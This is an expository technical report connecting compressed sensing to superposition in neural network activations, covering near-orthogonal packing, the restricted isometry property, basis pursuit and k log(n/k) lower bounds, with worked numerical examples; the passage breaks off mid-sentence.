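# Compressed sensing and the number of features a neural network can keep active at once

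## What problem do compressed sensing and neural activations share?

Compressed sensing is a branch of applied mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, are interested in it because a layer of a network seems to pose the same problem. A layer may have a few thousand dimensions, but the network appears to track far more properties of its input than that, only a few of which apply to any one input. How many such properties can a layer hold, and how many can be present at once before they become impossible to tell apart?

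### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of d numbers, the activation vector h. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Let the vector z list the values of all n features on one input, with a zero for each absent feature. Most features are absent from most inputs, so z is sparse. The vector z is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of active features.

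The usual model connects h to z by giving each feature a fixed direction in the d-dimensional space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's value:

h = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and A, called the dictionary, is the d-by-n matrix with these directions as its columns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses nearly this equation to formalize the "linear representation hypothesis", adding the condition that no feature value is negative. "Linear" here describes only the step from z to h. The features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

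Some direct evidence supports the additive part. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) generated images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and passed all three through an image-recognition network. The activation vectors of the first two images added up to roughly the vector of the third. Across ten further examples, the match was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples are few, and they combine two objects rather than a hundred features, so the equation remains a working assumption.

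If n is no larger than d, the directions can all be at right angles to each other, and the inner product of h with a unit-length aᵢ then equals zᵢ. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The inner product with one direction then also includes part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of five directions in a plane that form a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at value 1, reading either of them by inner product gives 1.31.

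### The same equation in signal processing

In compressed sensing, z is an unknown signal, and each of the d measurements is a fixed weighted sum of its n entries. This gives d equations for n unknowns, and because d is smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the measurements. Knowing that the true signal is sparse can narrow these to one.

*Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) introduced the idea with a problem from medical imaging. Some scanners in effect sample an image's spatial frequencies along a small number of radial lines, in this case 22 lines with 512 samples on each. The common approach of setting the missing frequencies to zero produced severe artefacts. Candes, Romberg and Tao instead chose, from all the images that agreed with the samples, the one with the least total variation, which is roughly the total amount of change between neighbouring pixels.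 This reproduced the test image exactly. The test image consisted of flat regions, so the changes between neighbouring pixels were sparse, although many of the pixels were nonzero.

They proved a matching result for signals that are themselves sparse. Checking every possible support would take far too long, since the number of supports grows exponentially. Choosing the candidate with the smallest sum of absolute values, a procedure known as basis pursuit, is tractable, and it returns the true signal with high probability if the signal is sparse enough and the sampled frequencies are random.

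The parts correspond as follows.

| Symbol | In compressed sensing | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| z | the signal, with n entries and at most k non-zero | the feature values on one input |
| A | the measurement matrix | the dictionary of feature directions |
| h | the d measurements | the activation vector |
| – | the decoder, such as basis pursuit | whatever reads the layer: a researcher's probe, the next layer, a sparse autoencoder |

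(A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions.)

Levine calls compressed sensing the nearest classical analogue of superposition, but notes that an engineer knows the measurement matrix and has often designed it, while a network's dictionary is set by training and nobody writes it down. A researcher who has only activation vectors must therefore infer A and z together. The next layer of the network has an advantage over the researcher because training adjusted its weights alongside the dictionary.

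Inferring both at once is the older problem of sparse coding, which researchers applied to language years before the current work on superposition. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. It argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of tying, is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. To test this, the researchers merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, trained vectors for these, and compared the results with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten pairs and stayed above 0.7 when they had merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

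They then searched for a set of directions such that every word vector could be built from at most five of them. About 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions worked best. The five for "tie" lay near words for clothing, sports seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. The same structure applies to a running network, but the numbers do not, because k in this study counts the senses of a word, while in a network it counts the features active on an input.

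*A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, a later paper from 2018, made the link to compressed sensing explicit. It treats a combination of the word vectors in a text as a set of linear measurements of which words and short phrases the text contains. It also reports that two standard sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, are better measurement matrices for text than random matrices are. Many guarantees in compressed sensing concern random matrices, so they need care when applied to a trained dictionary, which may do better or worse.

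### Two features in one dimension

Two cases are small enough to work by hand, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use both in their survey. In the smaller one a single dimension carries two features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and their directions have opposite signs:

h = z₁ − z₂

A decoder can use ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, to estimate z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is active, both estimates are correct. If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder wrongly estimates both as 0. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p².

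The usual score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, at p = 0.01 it is 0.99, and it tends to 1 as the features grow rarer.

If the decoder can only output a multiple of h plus a constant, its best R² is the squared correlation between z₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of z₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the best R² is v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2. This result does not depend on the probability p, so rarity does not help a linear decoder. This is because a correct reading of z₁ has to be 1 at h = 1 and 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1, and no straight line passes through those three points.

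Sharing the dimension with a ReLU decoder gives a total squared error of 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and reporting the other as always absent gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. Guessing the average for the dropped feature lowers that error to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of exactly this size, ten for each combination of rarity and relative importance. The networks switched abruptly between giving the dimension to one feature and sharing it, and they learned to share it with opposite signs only when the features were sparse.

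### Three features in a plane

The other case has three unit-length directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −1/2. Feature values are zero or positive. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the activation vector's inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reading is exact for every t.

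When all three features are active at the same value, their directions sum to the zero vector. The layer's activations are then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The same problem occurs in signal processing. Candes and colleagues describe a signal of N entries that consists of √N evenly spaced spikes. Measuring every frequency except the multiples of √N takes nearly all the possible measurements, but they all come out as zero, as they would for a signal with no spikes.

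Two active features are an intermediate case. Let the first and second both have value t. The inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. A decoder that searches for the list of nonnegative values with the smallest sum that fits h recovers the true values. Every list that fits h has the form (t + s, t + s, s) for some number s, and among those with no negative entry, the sum is smallest at s = 0. The layer therefore contains enough information to recover both values, even though the ReLU decoder fails to do so.

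### How Elhage and colleagues drew the comparison

The toy model in the report by Elhage and colleagues is a larger version of these cases. It multiplies a list of n synthetic feature values by a learned matrix W to get a shorter vector h, then multiplies h by the transpose of W, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and the bias until the output resembles the input. With the ReLU and sparse features, the model stored more features than h has dimensions, which it never did without the ReLU.

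The toy model differs from compressed sensing in several ways. Compressed sensing recovers the signal by solving an optimisation problem, while the toy model has only one layer with which to recover it. Compressed sensing theory measures sparsity by counting non-zero entries, whereas the toy model fixes the probability that each feature is zero. The theory also requires a measurement matrix with suitable structure, but the toy model learns its matrix and often ignores some features to make others easier to read. Its features also differ in importance, so it can represent the least important ones less accurately.

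Because the toy model's decoder is weaker than the ones used in compressed sensing, they borrow that field's lower bounds on the number of dimensions any decoder needs. If no algorithm can recover k active features out of n from fewer than d dimensions, a single layer with a ReLU can't either. The lower bounds therefore limit the amount of superposition. Their proof turns the toy model into a recovery algorithm that runs the model, takes the k largest outputs as the support, and solves for the values on that support that reproduce h. The known lower bound, of order k log(n/k) dimensions, then applies.

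The proof assumes that the toy model recovers its inputs to within a small error and that W has the restricted isometry property, which means that it nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. A matrix that ignores a feature maps that feature's direction to almost zero, so it lacks this property. The cap is therefore better supported for an idealised version of the model than for the models that training produces. It is also only an upper limit for every decoder, which is not evidence that a particular network comes close to it.

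### Who decodes, on which inputs, and to what error

Some bounds of this kind appear to contradict each other. Shi and colleagues trace most of these apparent conflicts to different choices of decoder class, input distribution and permitted error.

The decoder matters even in one dimension, where a ReLU gives an R² near 1 and a linear map gives 1/2 on the same activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) generalize this distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They separate linear representation, h = Az, from linear accessibility, which also requires that a linear map can recover the features from h. They prove that linear accessibility needs more dimensions.

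A guarantee may cover every k-sparse input, including the worst combination of overlapping features, or only nearly all typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that networks mostly handle typical inputs and that far fewer dimensions suffice for these. In the plane with three directions, a guarantee for every input must exclude the case where all three are active, however rarely it occurs.

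Whether the scheme works depends on how much error is acceptable. It fails for any p above zero if the two features in one dimension must be recovered exactly on every input, but if an R² of 0.95 is enough, the ReLU decoder works as long as each feature is active on no more than one input in 21.

### A running example

To make the bounds comparable, this report uses the same example for each, with n = 1,000,000 features, k = 100 of them active on an input, and d = 4,096 dimensions. All logarithms are natural. The example has about 244 features per dimension and about 41 dimensions per active feature. The word embeddings of Arora and colleagues had about 7 directions per dimension and 60 dimensions per direction in use, so the example packs its features far more densely.

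If all the features are equally common, each is active on one input in 10,000. Doubling n while k stays at 100 makes each feature half as common. If the features keep their frequency instead, k doubles too. Elhage and colleagues noted that when the frequency is fixed, their cap on the number of features grows only in proportion to d, although the formula at first seems to allow exponential growth.

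## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in d dimensions?

Interference comes from overlap between feature directions. The usual measure of overlap is the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length directions. If μ is 0, all the directions are at right angles, so there can be at most d of them, but many more fit if μ can be slightly above 0. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is often cited for this fact, is about a different question and implies only a weak version of it.

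### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The lemma concerns the distances among a finite set of points. Take any n points, in a space of any number of dimensions, and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a map f into d dimensions, with d of order log(n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, note that every proof of the lemma known at the time picks the map f at random, without looking at the points. A random linear map has only a tiny probability of distorting a given distance by more than ε. If that probability is smaller than one divided by the number of pairs of points, some map preserves all the distances to within ε.

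The bound does not depend on the original number of dimensions. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 greyscale images of a million pixels each. With one common value of the constant and ε = 0.1, about 7,000 dimensions are enough to preserve the distances between them, and 10 million images would need only about 13,000.

Applying the lemma to n orthogonal unit vectors and the origin gives n nearly orthogonal directions. The lemma roughly preserves the vectors' distances from the origin and from each other, which keeps their lengths near 1 and their angles near 90 degrees. But the resulting count is low, because the lemma has to work for every set of n points and this set is unusually easy. Luisto calculates that the lemma guarantees only about 13 directions in 768 dimensions when inner products may reach 1/3. A direct argument guarantees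 about 1.8 billion.

### Packing with random signs

The direct argument, which Garg and colleagues also use, starts with random directions. We choose each of the d entries of each direction independently to be +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every direction has length exactly 1.

The inner product of two such directions is the sum of d independent random signs, divided by d. Its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average, gives

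Pr(|⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is no more than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs (the union bound), which is less than n² exp(−dμ²/2). If this is at most 1, some set of coin flips must give n directions with coherence below μ. Solving for n and for d gives

n ≤ exp(dμ²/4), or equivalently d ≥ 4 log(n)/μ²

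At d = 4,096, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2, because doubling the tolerance μ quadruples the exponent. At μ = 0.05 it guarantees only 12, fewer than the 4,096 directions in an orthogonal set. It guarantees more than 4,096 only when μ is above about 0.09. The formula shows only that a set of the given size exists. For a single random draw to produce such a set with 99% probability, n has to be ten times smaller.

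For the million features of the running example, the formula gives μ = 0.116. A typical pair of random sign directions overlaps much less, by about 1/√d = 0.016, but a million directions form 500 billion pairs. If the overlaps roughly follow a bell curve, the largest should be about seven standard deviations from zero, at 0.11, which is close to the formula's value.

A designed dictionary can do better than a random one. Larsen and Nelson point to constructions from Reed–Solomon codes, which are error-correcting codes built from polynomials. One of these suits 4,096 dimensions because 4,096 = 64 × 64. It splits the coordinates into 64 blocks of 64 and assigns a vector to every polynomial p of degree at most 3 over the finite field with 64 elements, a number system in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold. The vector for p has the entry 1/8 at position p(i) of block i, for each of the 64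 blocks, and zeros everywhere else, so its length is 1. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 3 of the 64 points, so their vectors have an inner product of at most 3/64, or 0.047. This gives 64⁴ directions, about 16.8 million, at less than half the coherence that a million random ones would have.

### Limits on packing

Comparing areas on the sphere gives almost no information about how many more directions a clever design could fit. For example, Luisto's area bound would allow 10⁶¹⁸ exactly orthogonal directions in 4,096 dimensions, where the true maximum is 4,096.

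The n-by-n matrix of all the inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ gives a much better limit. It has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². Putting the two together gives the Welch bound:

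μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.0156. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a dictionary reaches the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame. The directions in such a frame cover the space evenly, and every pair has the same absolute inner product.

The Welch bound tightly limits the number of directions when the tolerance μ is small. At μ = 0.011, fewer than 8,192 directions fit in 4,096 dimensions. However, the lower bound it places on μ never exceeds 1/√d, or 0.0156 here, however large n is, so on its own it does not limit the number of directions at μ = 0.02.

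Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, closes most of this gap by raising every entry of the matrix to a power p. The ones on the diagonal stay as they are, and the other entries shrink to at most μᵖ. The rank, which is the number of independent rows, grows, but only to a limited extent. Applying the eigenvalue argument to the new matrix then gives a stronger result. If an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and entries of at most μ elsewhere, with μ between 1/√n and 1/2, its rank is at least

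c log(n) / (μ² log(1/μ))

for some constant c. The rank of the matrix of inner products is at most d, so log(n) can be at most of order dμ² log(1/μ). Random signs achieve order dμ². For a fixed tolerance, then, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d but no faster, and the best design improves the exponent by at most a factor of order log(1/μ). The theorem does not require the matrix to be symmetric, which is why Garg and colleagues could also use it against linear probes that differ from the feature directions.

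Alon leaves c unspecified, so the theorem gives no figure for the running example. Larsen and Nelson quote a version of the Welch bound that also uses powers and has explicit constants:

μ²ᵖ ≥ (n / C(d + p − 1, p) − 1) / (n − 1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With p = 5, the bound implies that 6 × 10¹⁷ directions in 4,096 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.025, while the random-sign argument guarantees a set with coherence of at most 0.2. For a million directions, values of p above 1 don't raise the lower bound above 0.0156.

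### The lemma is optimal for distances

Alon's theorem shows that the number of dimensions in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma can be reduced by at most a factor of order log(1/ε). Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, ruled out this saving for linear maps. Their 2016 paper extends the result to all maps, for nearly all useful values of ε, by constructing sets of n points that no map can send into fewer than order log(ε²n)/ε² dimensions while preserving distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

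Larsen and Nelson used the coordinate axes together with many sums of axes as their hard case. They could not use nearly orthogonal vectors, because at very small tolerances the Reed–Solomon constructions fit those into fewer dimensions than the lemma uses. Each sum combines k = 1/(256ε²) axes and is scaled to length 1, so an axis has an inner product of 16ε with any sum that includes it and 0 with any other. A map that preserves all the distances changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so one can still tell from the mapped points which axes are in each sum. The number of possible collections of sums is enormous, and a space with too few dimensions has too few distinguishable arrangements of points to match them.

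Each of those sums has the form of an activation vector with k equally active features. In terms of k, the bound is of order k log(n/k) dimensions, the same expression as in compressed sensing. The hard part of preserving distances is therefore keeping the sums apart, which a packing result does not address.

*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the remaining cases, where ε is close to 1/√n. The dimension needed in the worst case is of order log(2 + ε²n)/ε², unless the original dimension or n − 1 is smaller. Jain achieves this bound with a linear map that repeatedly halves the dimension and, unlike the usual random map, adapts each halving to the points.

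### Why packing is not recovery

When many features are active at once, their interference can add up. The inner product of h with the probe aᵢ is

⟨aᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other active features j

If every feature value lies between −1 and 1, each term in the sum is at most μ in size, so the error is at most kμ. For features that are either 0 or 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to tell present from absent, so the coherence bound guarantees a correct reading when up to about 0.5/μ features are active. The results below are for random signs in 4,096 dimensions.

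| Coherence μ | Directions certified | Active features certified at error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 5 |
| 0.116 | 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 10 billion | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |

The more random directions a dictionary contains, the fewer active features the guarantee covers. With a million directions it covers four, while the running example has 100, for which kμ is 11.6. This figure somewhat overstates the possible error, because no probe has 100 neighbours that all overlap with it by the maximum amount. Even so, the 100 directions that overlap most with a given probe would add up to an error of about 6, twelve times the tolerance. Such a combination may be very rare in practice, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

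Better packing helps only a little. The Reed–Solomon dictionary guarantees ten active features. A dictionary that reached the Welch bound would guarantee 32, the most that the kμ argument can give for any dictionary of this size. In general, whenever the total number of features n is much larger than d, the argument can guarantee at most about 0.5√d active features.

Near-orthogonality alone therefore does not show that a model can use exponentially many concepts at once. The forum post *how much superposition is there* calculates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere far less than 100,000 concepts in 768. The packing formula likewise gives a coherence of 0.12 for the larger collection and 0.24 for the smaller. But a coherence of 0.12 again guarantees only four active concepts at an error of 0.5. Garg and colleagues prove that one linear read-out can serve exponentially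 many directions if the number active at any one time stays fixed. Adding more nearly orthogonal directions does not raise the number that can be active together.

Shi and colleagues make the same point with three directions in a plane, which are as far apart as possible but still cancel when all three features are active.

Near-orthogonality isn't necessary either. Garg and colleagues start from a nearly orthogonal set, add the same large vector to every feature direction, and add a second large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. This makes the feature directions almost parallel but barely changes their inner products with the probes, so the features are about as readable as before.

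Trained networks may well contain shared components of this sort. Luisto measured the vectors that several language models assign to words and word fragments before any processing (their input embeddings). The average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.27 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, whereas random vectors would average about 0. An embedding probably combines several features, so these figures don't measure the coherence of a feature dictionary, but they are a reason not to assume that a trained dictionary looks like a random one.

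The limit of order √d applies to the kμ argument, and a different argument may guarantee more active features. Coherence measures the overlap between two directions at a time, and the kμ argument uses the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. The restricted isometry property constrains whole groups of directions together, and Shi and colleagues note that it can guarantee larger numbers of active features for decoders that search for a sparse solution.

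## Where does k log(n/k) come from, and what does it guarantee?

The expression k log(n/k) comes from counting the possible supports, which are the sets of features that could be active. When k of n features are active, there are C(n, k) possible supports, a number between (n/k)ᵏ and (en/k)ᵏ. Its logarithm therefore lies between k log(n/k) and k log(n/k) + k. The running example has about 10⁴⁴² possible supports, so specifying one takes 1,468 bits, or about 15 per active feature.

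A decoder that recovers z also recovers its support, so the activation vector must contain at least this much information. Converting that amount into a number of dimensions requires a further assumption about precision.

### Bits and dimensions

An exact real number can hold any number of bits, and even a rounded one can hold many. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 45 times as many bits as are needed to specify the support, and 92 of them would be enough. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) point out in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* that a non-linear scheme can list the k values and their positions, which takes about 2k numbers. A layer that follows h = Az can't do this, because each feature must always contribute the same direction.

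With exact arithmetic, a linear scheme does just as well. If two different k-sparse vectors z and z′ produce the same activation vector, then A(z − z′) = 0, where z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. This is impossible if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, and random Gaussian directions in 2k dimensions have that property with probability 1. So 200 dimensions are enough for the running example, however large n is. Fewer than 200 are never enough, because any 200 directions would then be linearly dependent, and splitting the dependence into two halves would give two 100-sparse vectors with the same activation vector.

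Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, give almost the same figure, 2k + 1, for random measurements. They add that a decoder would in general have to search through all sets of k directions to find the right one.

Such small dictionaries also need extreme precision. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, describe a design for k = 1 that takes only two measurements, a sine and a cosine. Applied to features, this design spaces n directions evenly around a circle, and the angle of h identifies the active feature, provided its value is positive. With a million features, neighbouring directions are about 6 millionths of a radian apart, so an error of about 3 parts in a million makes the decoder choose the wrong one. Rounding to 16 bits can introduce errors of one part in 2,000 or more.

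Noise limits the information that each dimension can carry. By Shannon's capacity formula, a dimension with Gaussian noise carries at most ½ log(1 + S) nats, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Identifying the support in the running example takes 1,018 nats. Doing so reliably requires at least about 2,900 dimensions if signal and noise are equally strong, and at least about 440 if the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. For any fixed S, the minimum is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible supports, which is of order k log(n/k).

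### The restricted isometry property

For recovery to survive noise, different sparse vectors must produce activation vectors that are well separated. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition that ensures this. A dictionary A has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order s, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every s-sparse vector z. Any s of the directions then behave almost like an orthogonal set.

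The order that matters for telling k-sparse vectors apart is 2k, because the difference z − z′ is 2k-sparse. The RIP of order 2k gives

‖Az − Az′‖² ≥ (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖²

so no two k-sparse vectors can share an activation vector. It also gives a margin. Take two inputs that each have 100 features active at value 1 and have 99 of these in common. Their feature vectors are √2 apart, so with δ = 1/2 their activation vectors are at least 1 apart, and an error shorter than 0.5 can't make one closer to the other. Blanchard and colleagues note that only the lower half of the RIP is needed here.

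Coherence can't establish this property for the running example. Adding up the worst possible overlaps among s directions bounds δ by (s − 1)μ, which is about 23 for 200 random directions with μ = 0.116. The bound is loose because the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel. By the limits Blanchard and colleagues quote for Gaussian matrices, a typical set of 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions changes squared lengths by factors between about 0.61 and 1.49. The hard part is showing that no other set of 200 is much worse.

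### Why random dictionaries have the property

Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, start from a single fixed vector x. If the entries of A are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, or random signs divided by √d, then

Pr(|‖Ax‖² − ‖x‖²| ≥ ε‖x‖²) ≤ 2 exp(−c(ε)d), where c(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6

This is the kind of concentration bound that also proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

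The next step extends the bound to all the vectors on one support of size k. There are infinitely many, but a net of (12/δ)ᵏ unit vectors comes within δ/4 of every unit vector on the support. The concentration bound, with ε = δ/2, applies to each point of the net. Now let 1 + a be the largest factor by which A stretches any vector on the support. Every unit vector is a net point plus a remainder no longer than δ/4, so

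1 + a ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + a)δ/4

which implies that a is at most δ. A similar argument limits how much A can shrink a vector.

The last step is a union bound over the supports, of which there are at most (en/k)ᵏ. The probability that A fails on any of them is at most

2 exp(−c(δ/2)d + k[log(en/k) + log(12/δ)])

Each extra dimension lowers the probability of failure by a constant factor, so d needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of supports. The property holds with high probability once d exceeds some constant times k log(n/k).

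Baraniuk and colleagues leave that constant unspecified, and the one implied by their proof is large. For order 200 in the running example, the exponent becomes negative only at about 58,000 dimensions, even with δ close to 1. The proof establishes how the required number of dimensions grows, but it is too loose to determine whether 4,096 are enough.

### Basis pursuit

The RIP of order 2k makes the sparse solution unique, but finding the sparsest vector that fits a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general. Basis pursuit is a linear program, so standard software can solve it. Candes and Tao proved that under a somewhat stricter condition on the restricted isometry constants, basis pursuit recovers the sparse solution exactly. The guarantee covers every k-sparse z, and probability enters only if the dictionary is drawn at random. Baraniuk and colleagues credit Donoho with independently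 finding sufficient conditions. Garg and colleagues restate the result for features, saying that there is a dictionary with on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions from which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse feature vector exactly.

*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) extended the guarantee to noisy measurements. Suppose h equals Az plus an error of length at most η. The decoder chooses the vector ẑ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all vectors x with ‖Ax − h‖ ≤ η. The proof concerns the decoder's mistake, e = ẑ − z.

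1. The true z is one of the candidates, so the sum for ẑ is no larger than the sum for z. It follows that the entries of e outside the support of z have a total absolute value no greater than those inside it.
2. Sort the outside entries by size and cut them into blocks of 3k. Because their total is limited, most of the length of e lies in the support together with the first block, which makes 4k entries.
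3. By the RIP, A can't shrink this 4k-sparse part much, and the remaining blocks are too small to cancel it. So ‖Ae‖ is at least a fixed fraction of ‖e‖.
4. Both Az and Aẑ lie within η of h, so ‖Ae‖ is at most 2η. The mistake e is then at most a constant times η.

The argument works when δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, where δₛ is the restricted isometry constant of order s. If δ₄ₖ is 1/5, the recovery error is at most about 8.8η. Without noise, the error is zero. No decoder can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, since even one given the support in advance would have an error of about η.

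A second theorem in the same paper covers vectors that are only approximately sparse. Its error bound has an extra term proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest entries, divided by √k. This term can be large when there are many weak features. Suppose 100 features are active at value 1 and 1,000 more at value 0.01. The weak features have a combined length of only 0.32, but their values add up to 10, and with k = 100 and δ₄ₖ = 1/5 the theorem allows an error of about 8.8. The true vector has a length of about 10, so the guarantee is almost useless here, although the actual error may be much smaller.

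### The matching lower bound

Do Ba and colleagues proved that no linear scheme can use fewer than order k log(n/k) measurements if its decoder meets a certain standard of accuracy. For every vector z, sparse or not, the estimate ẑ must satisfy

‖ẑ − z‖₁ ≤ C ‖z − z′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, C is a constant, and z′ is the best k-sparse approximation to z. Exactly sparse vectors must therefore come back without error, and small departures from sparsity may cause only proportionate errors.

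For a fixed dictionary, the proof chooses a large collection of vectors, each with k ones and otherwise zeros, such that any two differ in at least k positions. It surrounds each with a ball of radius k/(3 + 2C), measured by sums of absolute values. If the images of two balls under A overlapped, the decoder would have to give the same answer for a point in each, and the accuracy standard would put that answer less than k/2 from both centres. The centres are at least k apart, so the images can't overlap. All of them fit inside the image of one larger ball, whose volume is (4 + 2C)ᵈ times that of each small image. Hence

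d ≥ log(number of vectors in the collection) / log(4 + 2C)

and the collection can be large enough for its logarithm to be of order k log(n/k). In this setting, each dimension multiplies the number of distinguishable supports by at most a constant.

The result also holds for dictionaries drawn at random, where the decoder has to succeed on each fixed vector only with probability 3/4. The proof adds together about log(n) sparse vectors, each larger than the previous one by a constant factor. A good decoder can identify the largest, subtract it, and repeat, recovering order k log(n/k) log(n) bits in total. If each measurement has a precision of order log(n) bits, at least order k log(n/k) measurements are necessary. Rounding extends the argument to matrices of unlimited precision. *(1+eps)-approximate Sparse Recovery* (2011) converts bits to measurements in the same way for stricter accuracy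 standards. The textbook *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stresses that the original bound applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power.

The bound depends on the accuracy standard. In exact arithmetic, 2k measurements identify every exactly sparse vector, so the logarithm comes from requiring robustness on nearly sparse vectors. Do Ba and colleagues also show that the logarithm is needed only when the disturbance is unfavourable. If the disturbance is a random point from a small ball like those in the first proof, order k measurements are enough, because such a point has a very small Euclidean length even when the absolute values of its entries have a large sum. Whether a network needs the logarithmic factor therefore depends partly on what its small errors look like.

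The k log(n/k) bound also assumes that the measurements are linear and fixed in advance. Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, report that about k log log(n/k) measurements can suffice under a related accuracy standard if each measurement can depend on the results of earlier ones. The model h = Az doesn't allow this because the dictionary A is the same for every input.

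### Where basis pursuit begins to fail

The order of growth does not determine where the boundary lies for a given k and n. Donoho and Tanner found it for basis pursuit and random Gaussian dictionaries by counting the faces of polytopes.

The vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope with corners at plus and minus 1 on every axis, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. A k-sparse vector, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, lies on a face with k corners. Multiplying by A flattens the polytope into d dimensions. If the face remains on the surface, every other vector with the same image has a larger sum of absolute values, and basis pursuit recovers the original vector. If the face ends up in the interior, some vector with a smaller sum has the same image, and basis pursuit returns the wrong answer.

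When k and n are large and n is much larger than d, nearly all faces of this kind survive if d is above

2k log(n/d)

and below this value a substantial share of them disappear. This sudden change is a phase transition. The logarithm contains n/d in place of n/k, which makes it smaller. For all the faces to survive, so that basis pursuit succeeds on every support and every pattern of signs, d has to exceed about

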